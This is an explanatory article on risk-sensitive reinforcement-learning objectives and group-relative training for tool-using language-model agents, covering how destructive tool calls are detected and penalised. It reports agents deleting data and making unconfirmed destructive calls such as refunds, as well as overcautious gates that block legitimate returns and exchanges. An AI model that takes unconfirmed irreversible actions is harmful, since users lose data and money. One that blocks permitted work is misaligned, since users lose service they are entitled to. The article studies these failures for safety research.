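# Risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

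## How language-model agents are trained and what a risk-sensitive objective changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Developers use it on language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task over several steps by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a payment service. This training usually aims for the highest average score. An agent can average well and still cause an occasional disaster, because many small successes can outweigh one deleted database. A risk-sensitive objective replaces the average with a quantity that depends on the spread of outcomes. It is risk-averse if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and risk-seeking if it gives extra weight to the best.

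The mathematics of risk-sensitive objectives is older than language models. Investors used it to describe the losses a portfolio might suffer on a very bad day, and control engineers used it to design machines that behave acceptably even in bad conditions. Applying their formulas to language-model agents takes some care, and it helps to see first what ordinary training does.

### An agent's rollout

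A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete run of an agent on a task. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a loop in which a worker program formats what the agent can currently observe as text, samples a reply from the model, and parses the reply into an action. The action can be a message to the user, a tool call, or a decision to stop. After a tool call, the environment returns new text, and the loop repeats until the environment ends the episode or the run reaches its maximum number of turns.

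The record of a run therefore alternates between two kinds of text. *VerlTool* (2025), which presents a training framework for tool-using models, writes it as

τ = {a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ}

where each a is a stretch of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote and each o is what a tool sent back. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. Then a₀ might be a command that lists folders by size, o₀ the listing, a₁ a command that deletes the largest folder, o₁ an empty line, and a₂ a message that the job is done. If the folder held the only copy of a company's records, nothing in the text need show it.

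### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the critic has to be about as capable as the model itself, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and it becomes unstable when the only reward is for whether the final answer is right. GRPO drops the critic and compares rollouts with each other.

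For each task, the current model (the "policy") produces a group of G rollouts; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. A checking program or a learned reward model gives each rollout a reward Rᵢ. The trainer then turns rewards into advantages, the numbers that say how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each rollout:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation, which Shen and colleagues compute by dividing by G rather than G − 1. If four of eight rollouts succeed with reward 1 and the other four fail with reward 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal.

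In the basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so training would penalise the folder listing in the disk-space example as much as the deletion that followed it. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. That version did better on two mathematics benchmarks, but it needs a way to score individual steps.

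Next comes the update. For each token the trainer computes ρ, the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout, and maximises

min( ρ Âᵢ , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ )

averaged over tokens and rollouts. The clip function holds ρ inside a narrow band. With ε at 0.2, say, a token in a good rollout earns nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad rollout faces no further pressure once its probability has fallen by 20%. That second half applies to deletions as well, however large the penalty. The clip only matters when the trainer uses one batch for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, at which point ρ is exactly 1. A separate term penalises the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability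 distributions differ.

For agents, the trainer also has to leave the text that tools return out of both the ratio ρ and the KL term. It does this by masking, which means marking each token by origin and summing the loss over the model's own tokens only. Without the mask, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, training would teach the model to predict retrieved documents that it never chose. *VerlTool* adds that such tokens can destabilise training, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) masks them for a similar reason, that they don't reflect the model's decisions. The tool output stays in the model's context, so in the disk-space example, training changes how likely the delete command is after that particular listing but doesn't train the model to predict the listing.

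### The average and its alternatives

Behind GRPO stands the objective that Shen and colleagues take as the common root of the whole family of algorithms:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and p(τ) for the probability of a rollout. This is the risk-neutral objective. Each rollout counts in proportion to its probability times its reward, so a loss of 10 that happens once in 200 runs costs 0.05, and five extra successes per hundred runs pay for it in full. GRPO's normalisation changes how much weight each task gets in an update, but the method still aims at mean performance, as Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, point out. Work on agent safety often shares this aim. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to check tool calls and to refuse harmful ones, and what it maximises is the expected value of a composite reward.

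The alternatives are easiest to define with quantiles. Let F(z) be the probability that the reward is at most z, and let q(u) be the smallest reward z for which F(z) ≥ u. Value at risk is then just the quantile at a chosen level α:

VaR(α) = q(α)

Banks and investors have used VaR heavily, with the sign reversed because they count losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that it is hard to optimise and can assign two portfolios held together more risk than the sum of their separate risks. A more basic problem for destructive actions is that VaR marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes within it are.

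Conditional value at risk, CVaR, averages over that tail:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

This is the mean reward over the worst share α of outcomes. Papers often write it as the mean of all rewards at or below VaR, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. The two forms agree for continuous rewards, but they can differ when the reward has a positive probability of exactly equaling VaR. Agent rewards are mostly concentrated on single values, since a great many runs score exactly 0 or 1. The integral form, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) state for losses in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, works in both cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999 that no single value has positive probability. They handled distributions without that property, along with finite samples, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general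 loss distributions* (2002).

Their 1999 paper also contains the trick that made CVaR practical. In terms of rewards it reads

CVaR(α) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − R)₊] }

where (·)₊ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. VaR is one of the values of η that achieve the maximum. The formula turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation, which a program can estimate from samples without first finding the tail, and it offers one route to a CVaR gradient for training a policy.

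Control theory took a different path. The entropic risk measure is

(1/β) log E[exp(β R)]

and it is risk-averse when β is negative. Very bad rewards then produce very large exponentials, which dominate the expectation. Howard and Matheson studied this criterion for sequential decisions in 1972 and coined the phrase "risk-sensitive Markov decision process", as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz recount. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, still call it the standard approach to risk-averse control, with CVaR as the more recent interest. When β is close to zero the measure is approximately E[R] + (β/2) Var(R), so a mildly negative β acts like a penalty on variance. A stronger β brings in the higher moments of the distribution too. There is no cut-off anywhere: every outcome counts, with a weight that grows exponentially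 as the outcome gets worse.

Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced them as weighted averages of quantiles,

∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

where the weights φ are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never rise as outcomes improve. Setting φ to 1 everywhere gives the mean. Setting it to 1/α up to α and to 0 beyond gives CVaR. The motive for going further is a complaint about expected shortfall, which is finance's other name for CVaR: it gives every loss inside the tail the same weight and disregards everything outside, as CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) objects. A sloping φ avoids both. There are also versions for a finite sample of N outcomes, which *Spectral measures of risk* (2002) proves to be consistent estimates as N grows, and a training group is exactly such a sample, if a small one.

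### Two policies, two rankings

Policy A succeeds in 90% of runs and fails harmlessly in the other 10%. Policy B succeeds in 99%, fails harmlessly in 0.5% and destroys data in 0.5%. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a harmless failure and −10 for destroying data.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| VaR at 1% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| CVaR at 1% | 0 | −5 | A |
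| CVaR at 10% | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Entropic, β = −0.05 | 0.898 | 0.922 | B |
| Entropic, β = −1 | 0.841 | −4.705 | A |

Policy B's worst 1% of runs is half destroyed data and half harmless failures, so its CVaR at α = 1% is −5. Its worst 10% contains those same runs plus nine percentage points of successes, so its CVaR at α = 10% is (−0.05 + 0 + 0.09) / 0.10 = 0.4. Policy A's worst 1% and worst 10% consist entirely of harmless failures, so its CVaR is 0 at both levels. Policy A ranks higher when α is below 6%, and policy B ranks higher from there up to α = 100%, where CVaR equals the mean. A developer who adopts CVaR with α = 10% therefore has a nominally risk-averse objective but still gets the policy that destroys data once in 200 runs.

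In the table, VaR at 1% is the same for both policies, and would be even if the −10 were −10,000. The entropic measure also reverses its ranking of the policies, near β = −0.1. At the 10% level, the conditional-mean form of CVaR would have given policy B 0.94 instead of 0.4, because the threshold is a reward of 1 and every run scores 1 or less, so it would have averaged over every run.

A larger penalty for destroyed data can sometimes make a risk-sensitive objective unnecessary. The example used a penalty of −10, but at any penalty more negative than −18 the plain mean also ranks A above B. If a developer knows how many completed tasks would offset one deletion, a risk-neutral objective with the matching penalty already makes the trade-off the developer wants. The case for a tail objective is strongest when nobody can set the penalty with confidence, or when the developer would refuse the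 trade-off at almost any number of extra successes. But then somebody has to choose α or β, and the data can't determine that choice. Liu and colleagues doubt that one level of α could suit every application, and they train a single text generator that accepts α as an input, so that an operator can set it low for medical advice and higher for casual conversation.

### Whose tail?

Two papers that both optimise CVaR may be using the tails of different distributions. It helps to distinguish two sources of chance, which Shen and colleagues write as separate factors in the probability of a rollout: the policy draws an action given the current state, and a transition law draws the next state given that state and action. For a plain text generator, the transition is deterministic, since the next state is the old text plus one token. An agent has both sources of chance, but training changes only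 the policy, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the model's parameters and drop out of the gradient, as Shen and colleagues show. For example, an agent can learn to look for a backup before deleting anything, even though training cannot make backups more common.

The narrowest distribution is the set of rollouts of one task. For text, Liu and colleagues do the equivalent by taking CVaR over the possible responses to a single prompt and then averaging over prompts. If an agent's test environment resets to the same state each time and its tools are deterministic, all the variation comes from the policy's sampling. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a second language model to simulate the tools, so the same call can get different answers in different runs. Because the advantage depends only on the final reward, it reflects both the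 agent's choices and random variation in the simulator's answers.

A developer can also pool the runs of many tasks. The spread then reflects which tasks came up, and the policy has no control over that. Ren and colleagues partly do this by adding up the scores on several questions and taking the lower tail of the totals. They study mathematics, multi-modal reasoning and code generation, where the lowest scores come from problems the model cannot yet solve. Giving those scores more weight pushes the model to learn harder problems, which is a different aim from preventing damage.

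The choice between these two distributions can reverse the ranking of two policies even when α stays the same. Suppose there are 100 equally common tasks, and a policy always succeeds on 99 of them but on the last destroys data half the time and fails harmlessly otherwise. Pooled over tasks, its outcomes are exactly those of policy B, and its CVaR at 1% is −5. If CVaR at 1% is instead calculated for each task and then averaged, 99 tasks contribute 1 and one contributes −10, which gives 0.89. Policy A scores 0 either way if its harmless failures are spread evenly over the tasks, so the other policy ranks far below A under the first method and clearly above it under the second. Averaging per-task CVaRs is risk-neutral about tasks, so a developer worried about one dangerous task would want the pooled version.

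"The worst" may also mean the lowest-scoring component of a composite reward, such as the one in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, which covers safe tool use and sensible refusal, among other things. A designer might care most about that component. Within a run, the components are a fixed list that the designer wrote, so taking the minimum involves no probability. Each component's score does vary from run to run, however, so a designer can take the tail of the harm score alone. This prevents task completion from cancelling out some of the damage done along the way, as it can in a summed reward.

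A developer may also be uncertain about the environment itself, and may not know whether the database in front of a deployed agent will have a backup, or whether the folder named "test" is really used in production. Training includes this variation only if the developer deliberately samples different environments. Risk-averse objectives still give some protection. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that the measures in their family, which includes the entropic measure and CVaR, equal an average reward under the least favourable alternative distribution, with a penalty for moving far from the original one. For CVaR, the alternative may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 10%, policy B's destroyed data may become ten times as likely, and so may its harmless failures, which gives 5% × (−10) + 5% × 0 + 90% × 1 = 0.4, the figure in the table. But an outcome that has probability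 zero in the training environment keeps probability zero, so the objective offers no protection against a kind of damage that the environment cannot produce.

People ultimately care about the distribution after deployment, which covers real users, real permissions and perhaps attackers. Both sources of chance operate there, but training never samples from it. If deployment requests resembled the training tasks, an agent with policy B's rates that handled 1,000 requests a day would destroy data about five times a day, but the requests may differ from those tasks.

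### A group of eight

GRPO computes advantages from a small group of rollouts of one task, which doesn't capture any of these distributions in full. In a group of eight, for example, four rollouts might succeed (reward 1), three might fail harmlessly (0), and one might fail and delete data along the way (−10). The mean reward is then −0.75, compared with 0.5 if the deletion had counted as an ordinary failure. Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits how much an even larger penalty could change the advantages.

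A group of eight runs gives only a coarse estimate of a tail objective. The single deletion makes up the worst eighth of this group, so the estimated CVaR is −10 at α = 1%, 5% and 10%, even though the difference between 1% and 10% decided the ranking of policies A and B. Policy B deletes data once in 200 runs, so only about 4% of its groups of eight would include a deletion at all.

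## Deciding which tool calls count as losses

In the earlier examples, destroyed data had a reward of −10. Real training requires a way to detect that an agent destroyed something, judge whether that was a mistake, and assign a reward. A risk-sensitive objective only reweights those rewards, so errors in any of these steps carry through to the trained agent.

A tool call is destructive if it removes or damages something of value, and irreversible if nobody can undo or compensate for its effect. Neither property makes it a loss, because users often want things removed, as when the owner of a folder asks an agent to empty it.

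### Four sources of a loss signal

The simplest way to flag losses is with a rule, which takes as input the command with its arguments and whatever the program knows about the state beforehand. For the agent that was freeing disk space, a rule might flag any deletion outside a temporary folder. Rules take little compute and give the same answer every time. But a rule that matches text will flag a harmless search of a log file for "rm -rf", the Unix command that deletes a folder and its contents, and it will miss a Python script that deletes the folder through a library call. It will also flag a deletion that the user requested, unless it takes the conversation as input.

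*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses rules that cover the conversation too. It calls a run "effect-safe" if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, the agent didn't repeat any action that would have a further effect (such as sending an email), and the agent read the relevant data before each change. The fixed penalties in the next section also come from rules over commands.

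A program can instead compare the environment before and after the run and list any changes that the task didn't call for. This catches the Python script, because the comparison detects the missing folder however it was deleted. Kovalenko and Redchych use this check alongside their rules. They replay the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the environment and fail any run that changed something outside the goal. The two checks catch different mistakes. One of their trained models deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title in 12 of 29 tasks, yet the rules recorded only about two violations in the whole test set of 775 tasks. This is probably because their simulated user confirms every proposal it recognises, including one to delete the wrong event.

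Comparing snapshots misses harm that the snapshots don't record. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the recipients have read it. Someone must also list the permitted changes, or the comparison will count a requested deletion as damage.

Tool labels can identify losses without snapshots or a rule for every command. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer tools to language models. A server can label a tool as destructive, so classifying a call only requires looking up the label by the tool's name. Errors typically occur with general-purpose tools, because one label covers many actions. For example, a shell has the same label whether the agent lists a folder or deletes it.

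Finally, a second language model can judge each call using anything that fits in a prompt, including the user's request. It can recognise that the user asked for a deletion that a text-matching rule would flag, but it may flag a harmless command that looks alarming, such as dropping a throwaway database with "production" in its name. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the prompt includes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes an early prompt that gives the judge only the tool's name and arguments and asks for one word, "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". A judge can't tell from the name and arguments alone whether a backup exists.

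False alarms matter a lot when real losses are rare. Suppose an agent destroys data in 0.5% of runs, as policy B did, and a detector catches 90% of those runs but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The detector then flags about 2.4% of all runs, roughly four in five of them falsely. An objective that focuses on the worst 2% of runs would mostly teach the agent to avoid harmless behaviour.

### Why the "destructive" label is only advisory

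An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive rather than additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside entities. The protocol does not guarantee that these hints are accurate, and a server's operator can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. For that reason, the July version of the specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

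According to a post on the official Model Context Protocol blog (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Missing and coarse labels are a bigger problem in training than dishonest servers, because the developer usually runs the tools or a simulation of them. An unlabelled tool counts as destructive by default. This is a sensible precaution when it only triggers a confirmation prompt, but a trainer that turned the default into a penalty would punish every call to an unlabelled search tool. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers ship without labels. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered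 tools that found labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does. A fixed label also can't reflect the other tools in a session. For example, a tool that searches email becomes much riskier if the agent can also send data to strangers.

### Teaching models the effects of their tools

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld to test whether small models could learn to choose actions based on what their tools do. It simulates an office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has one of four declared effects. A "pure" tool only computes, a "read" tool reads data, a "write" tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, and a "destructive" tool deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. By default, the model doesn't see these declarations, but it does see an ordinary description of each tool and a written policy that requires it to confirm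 before any irreversible action.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate about 6,000 correct office runs and 15,000 public examples of tool use. They then continued training for 300 steps in four ways. The control received more supervised fine-tuning. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of known bad actions. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) did the same but used a frozen reference model to limit the suppression. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of a good action relative to a bad one at the same point in a conversation. None of these methods was reinforcement learning, though the paper proposes using the replay checker as a reward in future work.

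On the office tools, the original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks and solved 53% of the tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, it made no such calls and solved 99%. The harder test used an online shop with 17 tools that the model had never seen in training.

| Model | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4% | 7 |
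| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |
| Control | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

The fine-tuned models ran the shop better but were worse at asking before they spent money. They seem to have linked confirmation to particular tool names. To break that link, the researchers wrote each tool's effect into its description and renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated runs. Unconfirmed calls fell only slightly, from 24 to 19, and the fall in violations per task wasn't statistically significant. DPO was the most cautious, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower than the control's. NPO made 16 unconfirmed calls, but that result is unreliable because a second training run made 53. Another training recipe, which taught the model to decline when no tool fitted the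 request, raised unconfirmed calls to 64.

Supervised fine-tuning also increased unconfirmed calls in the shop for the three other models tested, all with under 4 billion parameters. Larger agents may generalise better, but a developer who penalises an agent for deleting calendar events shouldn't assume that it will become careful with refunds.

### Grading how far an action can be undone

POLAR distinguishes a file in the recycle bin from one that has been permanently deleted, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. It is a gate for agents already in use, not a training method, and it checks each call that would change something just before the call runs. For every such tool, a person writes down in advance whether and how somebody could reverse its effect. POLAR uses those notes and the current state of the environment to look for a way to reverse the call, and scores what it finds between 0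 and 1. The person's confidence in the note is w, which is also at most 1, and the file and refund are illustrations.

| Way back | Score | Deleting a file | Issuing a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | w | A restore tool brings the file back unchanged | Unlikely to exist |
| Inverse under a condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | The recycle bin keeps files for 30 days | The payment provider can still cancel it |
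| Partial compensation | w × (1 − loss weight) | Last night's backup exists | The shop can bill the customer again, less a fee |
| None | 0 | It was the only copy | It used up a single-use voucher |
| External effect | 0 | A partner's system has acted on the deletion | The money has left the shop's control |

Suppose an agent is about to delete a spreadsheet that someone has edited all day, and the only backup is from last night. With w at 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.2 for the missing edits, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80, so POLAR would block the call. If a restore tool with the same w could recover the edits, the score would be 0.95 and POLAR would allow the deletion. When undoing an action takes several steps, the action's score is the lowest score among those steps.

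Suppose the agent is about to refund $40 to the wrong customer, and the payment provider allows cancellation for an hour. With w at 0.99, the refund scores 0.99 and goes through. POLAR tests the condition against the state before the call, when the full hour remains, so the score is the same even if nobody notices the mistake until the next day. Without the cancellation window, the refund would count as an external effect and score 0, even if it were going to the right customer, because the score measures whether somebody can reverse the action, not whether the user authorised it.

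This caused trouble when Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on a customer-service benchmark, attempting 150 runs for each combination of six models and three domains. The average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. In the airline domain it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models, but in retail it fell by as much as 0.24. The blocked retail calls were mainly for returns and exchanges, which customers legitimately ask for.

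The grading itself may not have produced the airline gains. The researchers tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so this version was close to a blanket ban on changes, and it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full grading. They also compared POLAR with a model judge that reviewed each proposed change in two stages. POLAR earned more reward in all six airline combinations, and the judge earned more in ten of the other twelve. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show which method detects harm better.

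### Turning severity into a number

The crudest number is an indicator, which is 1 if the run caused a loss and 0 otherwise. It requires the fewest judgements, and Constrained GRPO, covered later, uses it as the cost. A tier carries more information than an indicator. Kang and colleagues didn't train on their scores, but a trainer could use 1 minus the score as the cost, which would be 0.24 for the spreadsheet with a backup and 1 without one.

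A reversibility tier doesn't measure the size of the loss, however. Losing the only copy of a shopping list gets the same value, 1, as losing the only copy of a customer database. Someone also has to choose the spacing between tiers. VaR ranks policies the same way under any spacing that keeps the order, but the spacing can change the rankings under CVaR and the entropic measure because they average over the values. When Kang and colleagues varied the loss weights for one model, the average reward moved by at most 0.053, which is within the noise. The cut-off had a larger effect, since moving it from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of logged airline decisions with an acceptable way to reverse them from 36.6% to 17.6%.

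Estimating losses in dollars puts them all on one scale. If the day's edits to the spreadsheet represent $300 of work, deleting it costs $300 when last night's backup exists, and the mistaken refund costs $40. Without a backup, the cost of deletion includes everything in the spreadsheet. However, the largest losses are the hardest to estimate (nobody has a reliable price for a leaked medical record, for example), and a tail objective depends on them most.

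### Tail objectives with only an indicator

Suppose a trainer records harm as an indicator, separately from the task reward, and a policy causes harm in a share p of its runs. For a cost, the bad tail is the high end, and the average over the worst share α is

CVaR(α) = min(1, p/α)

When p is below α, this is the average cost divided by a constant, so minimising it is the same as minimising the average. When p is above α, it stays at 1, so small reductions in p don't lower it. The other risk measures introduced earlier don't help either, because apart from ties they all rank policies by p, as the mean does.

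When losses are measured by their actual severity, the tail objective can rank policies differently from the mean. For example, policy C might lose $100 in 10% of its runs, while policy D loses $900 in 1%.

| Measure of cost | Policy C | Policy D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the indicator | 0.10 | 0.01 | D |
| CVaR of the indicator at 5% | 1 | 0.2 | D |
| Mean loss | $10 | $9 | D |
| CVaR of the loss at 5% | $100 | $180 | C |

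Only CVaR applied to dollar losses ranks the policy with frequent small losses above the one with rare large losses. If neither kind of loss were recoverable, both would score 1 under the reversibility tiers, and the comparison would be the same as with the indicator.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the task reward, as in the example of policies A and B, restores part of the ranking, because a run that destroys data then scores below a harmless failure. But it doesn't distinguish between destructive runs. If one run in a group of eight deletes a scratch file, another deletes the database, and they otherwise score the same, their rewards can't determine which of the two belongs in the worst eighth.

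## Fixed penalties for destructive actions in group-relative training

The simplest way to discourage an agent from deleting data is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward whenever it does. The objective stays risk-neutral, and the only new decision is the size of the penalty.

### When the right price is enough

As the comparison of policies A and B showed, maximizing the average reward with the right penalty can already produce the trade-off the developer wants. This holds generally if each outcome's reward reflects how much the developer cares about it, including what they would give up to avoid a small chance of it. The penalty for a disaster then already includes the developer's aversion to risking it, and adding a tail objective would count that aversion twice.

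Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use this theory to check whether a price is sensible. They take a bad, a middling and a good outcome and look for the probability p at which the reward makes a gamble exactly as good as the middling outcome for certain:

G(middling) = p G(good) + (1 − p) G(bad)

Suppose an agent scores 0 for doing nothing, 1 for success and −L for destroying data. The break-even success rate is then p = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 10, p = 10/11, so an agent that destroys data in about 9% of its runs and succeeds in the rest scores as well as an agent that does nothing. A developer who would rather switch the agent off than accept one deletion in 10,000 runs needs a penalty of 9,999.

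Published rewards for self-driving cars do badly on this test. Knox and colleagues could apply it to nine of the ten papers they studied closely. Seven of the nine rewards scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than leaving the car parked. Even the strictest would allow crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.) Researchers who set penalties by feel can evidently be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

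Uncertainty about the right penalty doesn't by itself defeat the argument for a fixed one. The average reward is linear in the penalty, so a developer who thinks the right penalty for a deletion is either 10 or 1,000, with equal probability, can use 505. Choosing a penalty is harder when the developer can't assign such probabilities, or when the expected penalty depends almost entirely on a guess about the worst case. But a CVaR objective would have to average over the same guesses.

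The other reply seems stronger to the extent that developers train with GRPO, because the algorithm changes the penalty even if the developer sets it correctly.

### How group normalisation changes the price

The earlier group of eight runs has four successes (reward 1), three harmless failures (reward 0) and one run that deletes data. The table shows the advantages that GRPO computes for this group for different deletion rewards.

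| Reward for the deletion | Success | Harmless failure | Deletion | Gap between success and harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| −100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

At a penalty of −10, for example, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 3.53, so a success gets an advantage of (1 + 0.75)/3.53 = 0.50. Increasing the penalty from −10 to −100 strengthens the push against the deletion by only about 1%. It also removes about nine-tenths of the remaining difference in advantage between success and harmless failure, so the agent learns almost nothing from the group about how to do the task.

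The harmless failures get a positive advantage once the penalty exceeds 4. This comes from subtracting the mean, and it makes sense because failing harmlessly is better than this group's average. The shrinking gap comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

No penalty can push the deletion's advantage in this group below −√7, or about −2.65. *ViRA* (2026), a paper about training agents that work with very large images, proves more generally that if one rollout in a group of N scores below all the others and the others tie, its advantage is −√(N − 1), whatever the size of the shortfall. With twelve rollouts, that is −3.32.

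When a group contains only two distinct rewards, the size of the penalty has no effect at all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for rewards of 0 and 1 the update from one group is

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where k is the number of successes, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the successful and the failed runs more likely. Shifting and rescaling can turn any other pair of rewards into 0 and 1, and *ViRA* proves that such changes leave the advantages as they were. So in a group with seven successes and one deletion, each success gets 0.38 and the deletion gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10,000. If the eighth run had failed harmlessly, it would also have got −2.65.

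When a good agent's group contains a deletion, it will mostly look like this. Policy B, from the earlier example, succeeds in 99% of runs, and in about 95% of its groups that contain a deletion, the other seven runs all succeed. Policy B fails harmlessly as often as it destroys data, so GRPO would discourage both about equally, even though the developer's rewards put a deletion 11 points below a success and a harmless failure only 1 point below.

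Tiny penalties have the opposite problem. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every run in a group fails, the extra reward may be the main difference between them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that difference as large as one in task success. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the household agents became very good at predicting but ended up solving at most 1% of tasks. Removing only that division restored success to the level of ordinary training. By the same arithmetic, if eight runs all fail and one is also penalized 0.01 for a needless tool call, that run gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had deleted the database.

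Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, work out which penalty the algorithm effectively applies. They study question answering in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and a refusal 0. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same formula as for the indifference point. But if the model refuses so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The effective penalty is therefore 1. At λ = 4.5 the threshold should be 82%, but training moves the model towards answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. An agent that usually declines a risky database migration could learn the same wrong threshold for attempting one.

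### Training without the division

The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. In the group with seven successes, a deletion scored −10 then gets an advantage of −9.625, while a harmless failure in its place would get −0.875, which preserves the developer's intended ratio of 11 to 1. Bay and Yearick show that this version is, up to a constant factor, an older unbiased estimator called RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. It follows the gradient of the average reward. With the division and rewards of 0 and 1, training with large groups instead follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate. This gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves.

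In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) give the clearest evidence that the division causes a bias when outcomes involve chance. They trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Reporting the true probability maximises that reward on average. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

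All the predictions in a group are scored against the same observed outcome. Once the model tends to predict high probabilities, the rewards in a group vary more when the event does not happen than when it does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so it weakens the training signal from the groups in which overconfidence was penalized.

The same mechanism can make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent can either delete a folder immediately or copy it first. Copying takes time, so it earns 0.9 instead of 1. In nine cases out of ten, a backup exists and deleting immediately is harmless. In the tenth, there is no backup and deleting immediately scores −10. The agent can't tell which case it is in. All eight runs in a group share the same case, and four runs choose each option.

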